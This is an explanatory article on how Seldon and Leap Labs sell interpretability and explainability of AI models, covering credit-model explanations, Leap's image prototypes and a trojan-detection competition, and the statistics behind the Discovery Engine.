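# Selling Interpretability: Leap Labs, Seldon and the British Market for Explaining AI Models

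## What does a company sell when it sells interpretability?

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. To build a modern credit-scoring model, a developer picks a general form, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, the model may predict well even though its developers cannot say why it treats one case differently from another. Business buyers and regulators usually speak of explainability, which has the narrower aim of giving people usable reasons for a model's outputs, most often one prediction at a time.

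Two London companies have tried to sell interpretability. Seldon, founded in 2014, built software that explains individual predictions. Leap Labs, founded in 2023, sells a service that trains models on a customer's data so that it can report what the models learned. The example of a lender's model that rejects a credit applicant shows what each company offers.

### Four questions about one refusal

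A credit model learns from a table in which each row represents a past borrower. One column, the target, records whether the borrower missed a payment, and the other columns, called features, record details such as income. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, built a small model of this kind to predict whether a borrower would miss a scheduled payment within 12 months. Their model is a decision tree, a series of tests on the features in which each result leads to another test or to a prediction. They built it to try out explanations and do not claim that it shows how lenders make decisions.

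One of the researchers' hypothetical applicants earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of the available credit. The decision tree rejected this applicant because of debt collection accounts from the previous 24 months, the only factor it tested on that branch. The researchers counted the rejection as a mistake.

The applicant wants to know the reason for this refusal. An explanation of a single prediction is called a local explanation. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. Suppose a lender runs a larger model on the same columns, and it gives the average applicant a 10% risk of missing a payment and this one 35%. An attribution method might divide the 25-point difference into plus 30 for the debt collection accounts, minus 4 for the high income and minus 1 for the low use of credit. These scores describe the model's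 behaviour but don't show whether debt collection accounts deserve so much weight.

Belton and colleagues found that this gap matters in practice when they showed their cases to 8,860 UK adults and asked them to accept or challenge each decision. One group saw only a description of the data available to the model, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, and judged 82% of decisions correctly. Groups that were told which features counted, and in which direction, either in addition to this description or in place of it, did 3 to 4 percentage points worse. A group that saw the exact decision rule as well did 7 points worse. For the applicant on £180,000, 77% of the first group challenged the refusal, compared with 6 points fewer in the groups told which features counted and 18 points fewer in the group that also saw the rule. People with the fuller explanations nevertheless felt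 more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers of a rule may check whether the lender followed it without asking whether it was sound. Explanations that named the important features did help by 2 points where the fault was a wrong entry in the applicant's data.

The lender's head of risk, by contrast, wants to know what the model relies on across all applicants, which calls for a global explanation. One method is to shuffle the income column, so that applicants are assigned one another's incomes, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Another is to plot predicted risk against income. Neither is much use to an individual applicant. In another case that Belton and colleagues built, the tree refused someone earning £280,000 without taking income into account, although income was among the features it could use. A chart ranking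 income as important would have misled that applicant about the refusal.

An analyst may use a model only as a means of learning about default among borrowers. A model trained on repayment records picks up regularities in them, and interpretability methods can turn some of these into statements a person can read. An invented example is that borrowers under 30 who use more than 80% of their credit and have recently opened two cards miss payments three times as often as average. This kind of work is called discovery, or knowledge discovery, and its results could also interest people who don't lend money, such as economists.

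Discovery requires checking patterns against data kept out of the search, a step the other uses can sometimes skip. A search through thousands of combinations of age, income and card use will turn up some that look striking by chance. The analyst therefore sets aside hold-out data, say 20,000 of 100,000 past loans, trains the model and searches for patterns on the other 80,000, and then checks whether each pattern recurs in the 20,000. This eliminates most flukes, but the test is limited because the hold-out loans come from the same lender and years as the rest. A pattern that passes may not hold in a recession, and passing does not show that opening cards causes missed payments.

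Finally, someone might ask what computation runs inside the model. Anyone can answer this for a small decision tree by reading its tests in order. A neural network is harder to read because it passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights and producing intermediate values called activations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the network's computations from these weights and activations. In a network that assesses credit applications, a researcher might look for an internal value that tracks how indebted an applicant is, change it, and see whether a refusal becomes an approval. Much of this research concerns language models, and one of its aims is to make advanced AI safe.

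### Working from outside the model or from within

Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Seldon's *Introduction* to its explanation software, Alibi, divides them into black-box and white-box methods. A black-box method needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. An auditor could resubmit the refused applicant with the debt collection accounts deleted, then with a lower income, and record how the prediction changes each time. A white-box method also uses the model's internals. If the lender's model consists of several hundred decision trees, such a method can read the tests in every tree and calculate the attribution from them. If the model is a neural network, the method can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. White-box methods are typically faster, according to Seldon.

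A lender that buys its credit scores from an outside supplier may have no access to the supplier's model, in which case it can use only black-box methods. A vendor that wants to serve every kind of customer needs both black-box and white-box methods. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Seldon's library, lists both kinds of algorithm, local and global explanations, and support for tables, text and images.

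Outside this field, "black box" usually describes a model too complicated for a person to follow, but here it describes how much access to the model a method needs. A black-box method can therefore explain a simple decision tree. A white-box method is not necessarily mechanistic interpretability. For example, a program that reads several hundred trees to compute an attribution still returns only one score per input and does not explain the model's intermediate steps.

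Seldon openly describes how its explanations can mislead. Its documentation cites a lender whose risk analysts check, before launch, that a model uses the same features a person would. If the loan records carry a bias that the analysts share, the explanation will look right to them and they will miss the bias. An engineer can also make the opposite error and reject a model that works well because its explanation is unfamiliar, though there is no reason to expect a model to sort cases as people do.

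### Leap Labs and Seldon

Alex Housley founded Seldon in 2014 with the aim of speeding the adoption of machine learning "to improve business performance and manage risk" (Seldon, *Our Mission*). Its main business was MLOps, the software and practice of deploying, running and monitoring models, and it offered Alibi alongside. In June 2026 the US company TrueFoundry announced that it had bought Seldon. TrueFoundry's chief executive, Bajaj (2026), described the purchase in *TrueFoundry + Seldon* as covering Seldon's "business and customers".

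Jessica Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded Leap Laboratories, known as Leap Labs, in 2023. The company traces the idea to 2019, when Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology and found that the models had sometimes learned things she did not know. It now sells access to its Discovery Engine, which *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes as an automated system for scientific discovery that combines machine learning with interpretability. The company has an office in London and was registered in Britain on 23 February 2023, according to CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd*, a copy of company-register data. Its launch announcement, however, describes a company incorporated in the United States.

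The companies differ greatly in size, and explanation was never Seldon's whole business. SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reports that Seldon raised around $33 million and lists PayPal and the credit reference company Experian among its customers. Bajaj describes such customers as users of Seldon's system for running models, and the announcement of the purchase does not mention explanation. The customer list is therefore weak evidence that anyone was paying for Alibi.

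Leap Labs and Seldon both charge for turning a trained model into something a person can read, but their customers want to learn different things. Seldon's customers already have a model they will keep using, and they want reasons for its predictions. Leap's customers have a table of data and want to learn about whatever it describes, so they may have no further use for the model once the patterns have been extracted.

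This changes what counts as a good explanation. Suppose a credit model has wrongly learned that people who apply at night are bad risks. A lender using Alibi can correct the model if the software reports this accurately, but the same report would be false if presented as a discovery about borrowers. Leap therefore has to show both that its methods read the model correctly and that what the model learned is true. The check on hold-out data helps test the second.

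### What a vendor can charge for

A vendor can sell a software licence. The buyer runs the code on its own machines, so a lender, for example, can keep its customer records in-house. The buyer pays for permission to use the code, though the vendor can grant some of that permission free. Klaise and colleagues presented Alibi in 2021 as open source. A later description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, calls it "source-available", meaning that anyone can read the code but the licence restricts some uses, such as production use without payment. Seldon's *Advanced Data Science*, a sales page for the paid version, advertises help to "debug, trust, and govern" models. A licence is hard to sell when free libraries offer similar algorithms, and much of what the buyer pays for is maintenance and a connection to its other systems.

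Leap sells its Discovery Engine as a hosted service called Disco, which means Leap runs the software itself. The customer uploads a table, names the target column and waits 3 to 15 minutes for a report. According to PyPI's *Disco Python SDK*, the page for the code that customers use to reach the service, runs are free if the results go into a public gallery. Private runs cost one credit, or $1, per megabyte for each level of search depth, so a 10.5-megabyte file at depth two costs $21. Leap Laboratories' *Disco*, a description on a software directory, gives different prices, with monthly plans from $49, and warns that free runs publish the data as well. A lender could hardly publish its borrowers' files, so it would have to pay for private runs and be willing to send those files to Leap.

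Some companies sell their specialists' time as consulting. A lender, for example, may have nobody who can choose between explanation methods or tell when one has gone wrong, so it can pay a consultant to examine its model and write up the results for its board. The work is tailored to the customer, but income grows only as fast as the staff, which makes consulting unattractive to investors who want rapid growth. Vendors often sell some consulting alongside a product. In 2023, answering questions under its launch announcement, Leap Labs said it expected either to sell access to its software over the internet or to give the code away and charge for a hosted version with "integration support".

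Finally, a company can sell findings. The customer pays for a statement about the world, such as which borrowers tend to default, and doesn't have to use a model or an explanation method. Disco's output comes close to this. For each pattern, it gives the customer its defining conditions, the size of the effect, a measure of how easily chance could have produced it, and a label of "novel" or "confirmatory" with references to published research.

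Under the pricing listed on PyPI, a customer pays according to the size of the file and the depth of the search, whether the run finds a dozen new patterns or none, so the customer bears the risk of finding nothing. A vendor could take on that risk by charging only for success, but buyer and seller would then have to agree on what counts as a new finding. At present, the seller's own software labels findings as "novel".

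## What has Leap Labs tried to sell since 2023?

Leap Labs first offered to inspect image classifiers that its customers had built. By 2025 it was training its own models on scientists' data and offering the patterns those models learned. Both products grew out of research that its co-founder Jessica Rumbelow did before the company existed.

### From pathology to a start-up

Rumbelow spent three years as a research scientist at the University of St Andrews, where she applied neural networks to digital pathology, the analysis of scanned tissue samples (The Org's *Jessica Rumbelow*). Some of her networks outperformed human pathologists, and she tried to understand how (Live Forever Club's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a later profile). Leap Labs says existing interpretability methods disappointed her, so she began developing her own. She also worked on AI safety at the company Aligned AI and in the research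 programme SERI MATS.

Rumbelow's work on language models drew attention. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Rumbelow and a fellow researcher, Watkins, found "glitch tokens" that make a model behave oddly. For example, a model asked to repeat one might return an unrelated word.

Funders concerned with AI risk paid for the company's start. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grant record, *Jessica Rumbelow*, lists a grant of $195,000 on 14 April 2023, which the fund's team made under the Long-Term Future Fund. Rumbelow had proposed a system to automate interpretability for many kinds of model, with commercial uses to pay for long-term research. Open Philanthropy recommended another $230,000 for research on "model agnostic" interpretability, meaning methods that don't depend on one design of model. It relied mainly on an outside technical adviser.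 Neither funder gave scientific discovery as the purpose of its grant.

In its 2023 launch announcement, Leap Labs said it was building a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would supply a model, ideally with its training data, and receive a readable account of what the model had learned. The company wanted every leading AI lab to use such a system eventually, and it expected new regulation to create demand for audits. It called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest". It planned to charge for access or hosting.

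In the announcement, Leap also said that the methods' results should not depend on a random starting point and that their settings should have a theoretical justification. It objected in particular to adjusting a method until its output looked sensible to people.

### The first product

Leap released a Python package called leap-ie on 7 September 2023 and had published 33 versions by the end of the year, according to the package index piwheels (*leap-ie*, 2023). It worked only on image classifiers, networks that score a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". These raw scores, called logits, can then be converted into probabilities. To use the package, a customer loaded a classifier, listed its classes and entered a key from Leap's website.

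The package first generated a class prototype, an artificial image that makes the classifier as confident as possible in one class. For the goldfish class, it could start from a blank image and calculate how the goldfish logit would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It then adjusted all the pixels slightly to raise the logit and repeated these steps, up to 1,500 times under one of its default settings. The calculation uses the network's gradients, so the method is white-box, even though Leap called its approach model-agnostic.

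Left alone, this procedure tends to produce speckled noise that scores very highly and that no person would recognise as a goldfish. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, the company's paper on the method, therefore added a penalty on high-frequency patterns, which are sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. In simplified notation, the procedure looks for the image *x* that minimises

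Loss(*x*) = −*h*(*x*) + *w* × *R*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is the logit for the chosen class, *R*(*x*) grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and *w* sets how much those differences count. Suppose a noisy image has a logit of 20 and a roughness of 30, while a smoother one has a logit of 18 and a roughness of 5. With *w* at zero the noisy image wins. With *w* at 0.1 the losses are −17 and −17.5, so the smoother image wins. Tagade and Rumbelow also rotated, shifted and resized the image at random during the process, which makes it harder for a pattern to succeed through an accident of exact pixel positions.

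The right value of *w* depended on the design of the classifier, and Leap found it hard to predict. It told users to lower *w* if their prototypes came out blurry and raise it if they came out noisy, and compared this to focusing a microscope. This looks very like the adjustment by eye that the company had criticised in its announcement a few months earlier.

The second step was to report "entanglement", meaning which other classes shared visual features with the prototype. Some overlap is harmless. An animal classifier will probably entangle "cat" and "dog", for example, because both have fur. Leap suggested that customers look for overlaps that made no sense in their field, because these could show where the classifier was likely to confuse classes in use.

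The last step, feature isolation, produced a mask that marked the parts of an image supporting a given class. The mask could be applied to a prototype to show which features two entangled classes shared. A customer could also apply it to a real photograph to explain a single prediction, so the package offered local explanations as well as global ones.

Leap illustrated the package's use with a hypothetical classifier trained to diagnose cancer from biopsy slides. If the laboratory that supplied most of the malignant samples also wrote on its slides, the classifier might learn to respond to the markings instead of the shape of the cells. It would score well on test slides from the same laboratory, which would carry the same markings, and then fail at another hospital. A prototype of the "malignant" class might reveal the markings without any test slides. Leap did not describe a hospital that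 had used the package this way.

### Did prototypes show what a classifier had learned?

Leap's method is a form of feature visualisation, an older technique for generating images that strongly activate some part of a network. Tagade and Rumbelow were answering a criticism by Geirhos and colleagues, who had found that networks process such images quite differently from photographs. If so, the images may reveal little about how a network treats real pictures.

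To test this, Tagade and Rumbelow used two well-known image classifiers, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, and 11 randomly chosen classes. For each class, they averaged the network's activations over 100 photographs, then measured how closely the prototype's activations matched this average at each layer. They used a rank correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The averages across all layers were as follows.

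| Network | Prototype | Photographs of the same class | Photographs of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| InceptionV1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The prototypes resembled the average photograph of their class slightly more than individual photographs did. A second measure, based on the size of the differences between activations, gave a similar result in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 in InceptionV1. Tagade and Rumbelow also show three ResNet-18 images made with the older technique, which scored between 0.22 and 0.33, while Leap's prototypes for the same classes scored between 0.53 and 0.61.

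This is a fair answer to the specific criticism, but Tagade and Rumbelow had chosen their rotations, shifts and changes of size by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one that scored best on the same rank correlation. Although the settings carried over to 11 other classes, high scores are less surprising for a method tuned to produce them. The scores also don't show whether someone looking at a prototype will draw the right conclusion from it.

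Two smaller tests addressed that question. The ResNet-18 prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that the classifier would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. They collected 50 pictures of each group from the internet, and the classifier was right on 72.5% of those showing lighter-skinned people and 60% of those showing darker-skinned people. (Fifty pictures cannot give exactly 72.5%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off.) Even if the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, samples this small would show a gap of that size nearly one time in five. The prediction is more believable because ImageNet, the training data, over-represented lighter-skinned people in gowns.

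The other prediction concerned mortarboards, the flat caps worn at graduations. The gown prototype contained a much clearer face than the mortarboard prototype, so a face might push the classifier from "mortarboard" towards "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboard pictures was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, although none of the pictures contained a gown. The average probability the classifier gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This is the more impressive result, because few people would have guessed that error. Still, the researchers chose and interpreted the prototypes behind both tests themselves.

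A competition run by other researchers gave the method a harder test. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier in which the organisers had implanted trojans, hidden faults that a particular trigger sets off. A spoon in the picture, for instance, could make the classifier answer "lawn mower". Entrants had to guess four secret triggers by any method. Tagade and Rumbelow identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed a Christmas tree where the answer was a potted plant. Two of the other four teams found all four triggers, one found three and one found only the spoon. A different team set the record in the competition's other task, which tested whether entrants' images helped ordinary people recognise 12 known triggers.

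Leap's three out of four is a respectable score, but the description of its entry openly reports a weakness. A prototype shows whatever raises the class score most, so strong, legitimate features tend to obscure subtle ones. Tagade and Rumbelow changed their objective for the competition to reduce this effect, but it persisted. They concluded that the method might be hard to use for finding trojans at scale. The same problem could affect Leap's cancer example. If the classifier relied mainly on cell shape and less on lab markings, the prototype might show only cells, and the customer would wrongly conclude that the classifier was sound.

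Other researchers have kept working on prototypes that need no data. *ProDG* (2026) generates them from a trained classifier's weights, with hospitals in mind, where privacy rules can make the training data unavailable. It draws them with FLUX, an image-generating model of the kind Tagade and Rumbelow had deliberately avoided. A generator makes the images easier to recognise, but some of what looks sensible in them may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

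### The move to scientific data

From the beginning, Leap Labs had the idea of learning from models. Tagade and Rumbelow wrote in 2023 that if a model could do something people could not, interpretability might reveal patterns in its training data that nobody knew about. They planned to try prototypes on tables of data and on language.

Leap Laboratories changed how it described itself in the middle of 2024. In May its careers page still said its mission was to use interpretability to unlock the promise of AI "fully, and safely". The last version of leap-ie came out on 4 June, after only six others that year. By September the company was describing itself in a job advert as a start-up that used deep learning and interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data", and said that applicants would work across many sciences. It may have decided on the change earlier, since companies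 don't always update such pages promptly.

Leap made its case for the new market in an entry to a start-up contest at The AI Conference. It argued that scientists collect data faster than they can make sense of it and test only the hypotheses they happen to think of. A neural network, it said, could find patterns without being told what to look for, and Leap's methods could then extract them. The company said research departments were losing "trillions" in failed experiments. It planned to begin with agricultural biology and materials science. It chose agricultural biology partly because companies such as Bayer work in both crops and medicines, so starting there could lead to the pharmaceutical market, which is harder to enter.

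Rumbelow also gave a more personal reason. *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, a post on Leap Labs' blog, describes faster scientific discovery as the real promise of AI and expresses hope for "superhuman medicine". By May 2025, the Live Forever Club profile presented scientific discovery as the reason the founders had started the company. That fits Rumbelow's experience in pathology, but it gives science much more prominence than the launch announcement did.

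These statements explain what attracted Leap to science, but not why it stopped developing the image tool. The following reasons are inference. The tool was useful only to an organisation that had built its own image classifier and worried about hidden faults in it, while a discovery service needs only a customer with a table of data. The leading AI labs, which Leap had named as eventual users, were by then concentrating on language models, which leap-ie could not handle. The competition may also have shown the team how difficult it would be to promise customers that a prototype would reveal subtle faults. Casper and colleagues published their account two months before the last release, but Leap has said nothing to connect the two.

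In July 2025 the company introduced its new system, which no longer required customers to have their own model, in *The Discovery Engine* (2025). The paper presents the system as a tool that can work from hundreds of samples in any scientific field.

### Money, staff and customers

The two grants total $425,000. Leap has also raised venture capital, but the amount is uncertain. Speedinvest's *Leap Labs*, an entry on the venture firm's job board, lists the company as part of the firm's network, which suggests that Speedinvest invested. Extruct AI's *Leap Laboratories Analysis*, a profile in a company database, puts the total raised at $3 million. Such databases often contain errors, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

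The company has stayed small. Its careers page listed four people in 2024, when it was hiring in London and San Francisco. The contest entry names four leaders: Rumbelow as chief executive, Jugal Patel as chief operating officer, Robbie McCorkell as chief technology officer and Zohreh Shams as chief scientific officer. The June 2025 benchmark paper by Foxabbott and colleagues has nine authors, all at Leap in London. Speedinvest lists one to ten employees and no open jobs.

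There is less evidence of customers. In its contest entry, Leap listed what it counted as two new discoveries, in plant biology and meteorology, and 11 collaborations in various sciences. It said it was also negotiating its first pilot in industry. Scientists were willing to share data with Leap, but these collaborations may have brought in no money, and it could not yet point to a company that had paid for a result. Leap has not published revenue figures or a list of paying customers.

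The current version, Disco, depends less on negotiated projects because customers can upload a table themselves. Its PyPI page lists patients, samples and transactions as examples of what the rows can represent, so the service is no longer aimed only at scientists. Disco does not accept images, the only kind of data that leap-ie handled. Leap also offers it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. An agent can submit a table, collect the results and, once it has attached a payment method, buy credits for further runs.

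Disco was still available in mid-2026. In July, a software directory carried a listing that Leap Laboratories had updated about two months earlier. In October 2026, anyone could also still download version 0.3.2 of leap-ie, the old image package, which had not changed since June 2024.

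## How does Leap's Discovery Engine get findings out of a dataset?

The Discovery Engine trains a model to predict one column of a table from the others, extracts patterns the model has learned, and tests them on rows left out of training. Leap has published the order of these steps and the name of its statistical correction, but not its method for extracting the patterns.

### Cleaning the table and training a model

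According to Foxabbott and colleagues, once the customer uploads a table and names the target column, the software automatically prepares the data. It fills in missing values, removes duplicate rows and outliers, puts numerical columns on comparable scales and converts categories such as "north" and "east" into numbers, using rules of thumb based on the data's statistical profile.

This saves a scientist time, but some of the choices could affect the findings. An extremely high crop yield might be a typing error or the most interesting field in the dataset, and a rule based only on the numbers can't always distinguish the two. The software may also misread a column. Disco can optionally use language models, and according to PyPI, without them it may treat the months 1 to 12 as unordered categories, losing the information that March is next to April.

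The software next trains several kinds of model, including neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It tries different settings for each kind and keeps the model that predicts best. It also monitors predictions on rows held back from training, because a model can memorise its training rows without learning anything general.

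Leap trains each model from scratch because a model pretrained on other data might introduce patterns that don't exist in the customer's table. In its blog post on scientific discovery, Leap Labs accepts that this approach can be expensive and depends entirely on the quality of the data.

### Extracting patterns

A pattern, as Leap uses the word, is a set of conditions on some of the columns, together with what happens to the target in rows that meet all of them. Each condition is a range for a numerical column, such as humidity from 72% to 89%, or a list of permitted values for a categorical one. If a pattern uses *k* columns and *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the permitted ranges or lists, a row with values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ in those columns matches when

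*x*₁ is in *S*₁ and *x*₂ is in *S*₂ and … and *x*ₖ is in *S*ₖ

For a numerical target *y*, the usual measure of the effect is

Effect = (mean of *y* in matching rows) − (mean of *y* in all rows)

If the target is a category, such as whether a patient has a disease, the engine uses the share of rows in that category instead of the mean. Foxabbott and colleagues also count a change in variance as an effect, so a pattern could describe fields whose yields vary unusually widely, even if their average yield is typical.

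Patterns in this form are easy to read, but some relationships don't fit it well. If yield depended on the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the soil, the software could only approximate that relationship with several patterns, each covering a range of values for each nutrient.

Leap doesn't disclose how it extracts patterns from the trained model. Foxabbott and colleagues mention only "novel techniques", and Leap's contest entry calls its algorithms "proprietary". The company hasn't explained how the software decides where a range begins and ends, how many candidates it considers, or what changes when a customer asks for a deeper search. The Python package doesn't reveal the method either, because it is a file of about 22 kilobytes that sends data to Leap's servers and fetches the results. The winning model may be a collection of decision trees, which has no useful gradients, so Leap can't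 be relying only on the gradient method it used for its image prototypes.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the model contributes. Data-mining researchers have long used subgroup discovery, which searches a table for conditions under which the target behaves unusually, without first training a predictive model. A model might help by smoothing out noise, so that the search starts with better candidates, but showing this would require comparing the two methods on the same tables.

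The secrecy matters less here than it would in a tool for explaining models, because a pattern that passes a fair test on new rows describes those rows correctly, however the software found it. The main drawback of a poor extraction method would be that it missed patterns the model had learned, so the customer never saw them.

In 2025 Leap divided its patterns into two groups. Foxabbott and colleagues use "discoveries" for patterns that the available data strongly support, and "hypotheses" for patterns that the model extrapolates from it. Suppose a dataset contains many humid fields and many with drip irrigation, but only three with both. The model will still predict a yield for the combination. Three fields are too few to confirm that prediction, but the software could report it as a hypothesis, and a scientist might decide to plant a trial to test it.

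A Disco "discovery" may be something scientists have known for decades. Leap Laboratories says it validates every pattern on held-out data, then classifies the pattern as "novel" or "confirmatory" depending on what other researchers have already published.

### The crop-yield example

Leap illustrates the output with an agricultural table of 5,012 rows, in which the target is yield in tonnes per hectare. The fullest version of this example is in Leap Labs' *Discovery*, a file of instructions for AI agents that use the service. The first pattern listed there has two conditions, humidity between 72% and 89% and wind speed below 12 km/h. Both hold in 847 rows, or 16.9% of the table. The average yield is 8.7 tonnes in those rows and 6.5 in the whole table. The headline figure of 34% is the difference of 2.2 tonnes divided by 6.5.

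Leap describes this pattern as an interaction, in which low wind "amplifies the benefit of high humidity", but the figures don't establish that. About 33% of the rows fall in the humidity range and 41% in the wind range. Suppose a field with neither condition yields 5.2 tonnes, the right humidity adds 2.0 tonnes whatever the wind, and low wind adds 1.5 tonnes whatever the humidity. Fields with both would yield 8.7 tonnes and the overall average would be about 6.5, as in the example, although neither condition amplifies the other. To find an interaction, an analyst has to compare fields with both conditions, only one, and neither. Leap recommends a chart that shows each condition separately beside the combination, which would help a careful reader.

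Another pattern in the example covers 634 rows with more than 45 mg/kg of nitrogen in the soil and less than 12 mg/kg of phosphorus, where yields are 18% below average. The description calls this "a diminishing returns effect", and the summary adds that it contradicts standard fertiliser guidelines. But one average from one group of fields can't show diminishing returns, which would mean that each extra unit of nitrogen improves yield less than the last. Leap tells agents to repeat these descriptions word for word, so the customer may never see the more modest claim that the data support.

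The example also gives p-values, which measure how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For the humidity pattern, the p-value is 0.0004, or 0.003 after correction for multiple tests. These values look too large given the rest of the example. If Leap held out a fifth of the table, about 170 of the held-out rows should match the pattern, and a gap of 2.2 tonnes across that many rows would give a p-value with dozens of zeros after the decimal point. A value of 0.0004 would make sense if only about ten held-out rows matched.

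Two other entries don't match Leap's definitions. Leap defines one as the size of the effect in the target's units, so it should be 2.2, but it is 0.34. The other is the average yield in the matching rows, so it should be 8.7, but the example gives 0.81. Leap labels the example "real output", but it is safer to treat it as a guide to the format than as evidence about crops.

### Testing patterns on rows kept back

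Chance findings multiply quickly as a search grows. Suppose a table has 25 input columns, and the software divides each into ten equal groups and considers every range of neighbouring groups. That gives 54 possible ranges per column, excluding the one that covers all ten groups. There are 300 pairs of columns, so the software could form 54 × 54 × 300 = 874,800 patterns with two conditions. If no column were related to the target and the software accepted every pattern with a p-value below 0.05, it would report about 44,000 false patterns.

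An analyst can avoid chance findings by demanding much stronger evidence, but may then reject real patterns. *Statistically sound association discovery*, a research page on this kind of search, reports that most attempts to control chance findings have had this drawback. Hold-out data avoids part of the problem, because the evidence needed in the final test depends only on how many candidates the software passes on, however widely it searches the training rows.

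A correction is still necessary because, out of 100 worthless candidates, about five will have p-values below 0.05 even on the held-out rows. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It is strict, limiting the probability of reporting even one false pattern. Leap Laboratories uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false (the false discovery rate).

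To apply it at a rate of 5%, an analyst puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit:

Limit = (rank ÷ number of tests) × 0.05

The analyst then finds the largest p-value that falls within its limit and accepts that pattern and every pattern with a smaller p-value. Here is the calculation for five candidates.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Adjusted p-value | Bonferroni limit |
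|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.01 |

The fourth p-value is within its limit and the fifth is not, so four patterns survive. The procedure accepts every pattern ranked above the last one within its limit, so the third would have survived even with a p-value of 0.032, which is over its own limit. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the first pattern. Disco reports adjusted p-values, calculated by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and dividing by its rank, which a customer can compare directly with 0.05.

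The more lenient rule suits exploratory work, where scientists expect to follow up the results and can tolerate a few mistakes. If Disco reports 14 patterns at a 5% rate, as in the crop example, fewer than one should be false on average. This guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Leap's patterns can share many rows, and Leap hasn't explained how it deals with the overlap.

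Leap's published account of its testing was clearer in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, Foxabbott and colleagues described holding back rows to check the models, but said only that Leap validated discoveries "using the available data", and didn't mention a correction for multiple tests. The 2026 description doesn't give the size of the hold-out or the number of candidates tested. Leap also doesn't say whether it uses the same held-out rows to choose the best model and to test the patterns. If it does, those rows have already influenced the search, and the test is somewhat easier to pass than it appears.

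The software can run on hundreds of rows, but it may miss much of what they contain. If a fifth of a 300-row table is held out, a pattern that covers 17% of the table would match about ten of the held-out rows. With so few matches, only a large effect would pass reliably.

A reader of the Leap Labs post asked how the company judged significance, and suggested counting the patterns that turn up by chance in a randomised dataset. Customers can test the procedure this way by shuffling the target column, which breaks any real connection with the other columns, and submitting the table. If the correction works as intended, about 19 in 20 such runs should return no patterns with an adjusted p-value below 0.05.

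### Comparing the survivors with published research

The software then uses semantic search, which matches texts by meaning, to look for publications related to the surviving patterns. A search about low wind could therefore find a paper on sheltered fields. Disco labels each pattern "novel" or "confirmatory" based on the results. It labels the humidity pattern novel on the grounds that earlier studies examined humidity and wind separately but did not report the combination.

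In the post on scientific discovery, Rumbelow herself warned that AI tools for reviewing literature can miss work that is behind a paywall or not in English. She also cited a figure of only 80–90% accuracy for retrieval and summary from Elicit, a company that makes one of these tools. Disco can label a well-known fact "novel" if its search misses a paper, so a specialist still has to check.

Novel patterns also call for more caution than the rest for a statistical reason. The 5% rate applies to the whole list, so the rate among novel patterns can be higher. Suppose Disco reports 100 patterns over many runs, of which 80 are confirmatory and 20 are novel, and five of the 100 are false. Chance findings are unlikely to match published research, so all five may well be novel. A quarter of the novel patterns would then be false, even though the whole list met its target. Leap's sample code keeps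 only patterns that are both significant and novel, the selection most exposed to this problem.

Finally, the software produces a report. In 2025 this was a PDF with statistical evidence, effect sizes and a ranking by novelty, and it came with an interactive dashboard and exported code. Disco provides a web report with a written summary, the patterns, a ranking of the columns by importance and a table of correlations. It can also plot a surface showing how the target varies with two columns at once.

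Foxabbott and colleagues wrote that the system used language models only after it had validated the patterns, so that prior literature could not influence the findings. Disco's language-model option now also covers "smarter pre-processing", according to PyPI, so language models can affect how the software reads the table before it trains anything. This may well prevent mistakes such as the one with months, but language models are no longer as separate from the search for patterns as they were in 2025.

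### Problems that pass every test

Hold-out tests and statistical corrections guard against chance findings, but they can't detect when a customer misinterprets a relationship that is real in the data.

Confounding is the most familiar reason a pattern can hold in held-out data without being causal. Humid fields with little wind may yield more because they lie in sheltered valleys with richer soil. The pattern would then recur in every held-out sample from the same farms, but raising the humidity on a windy hill would not help. Another reader of the Leap Labs post argued that it is usually impossible to learn causes from observational data, and that Leap's approach assumes that the interpretation reflects the model and that the model reflects the process behind the data. The reader proposed adding a decoy column that is correlated with the target but created after data collection, so it cannot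 be a cause. If the software ranks the decoy as important, its other findings may not be causes either.

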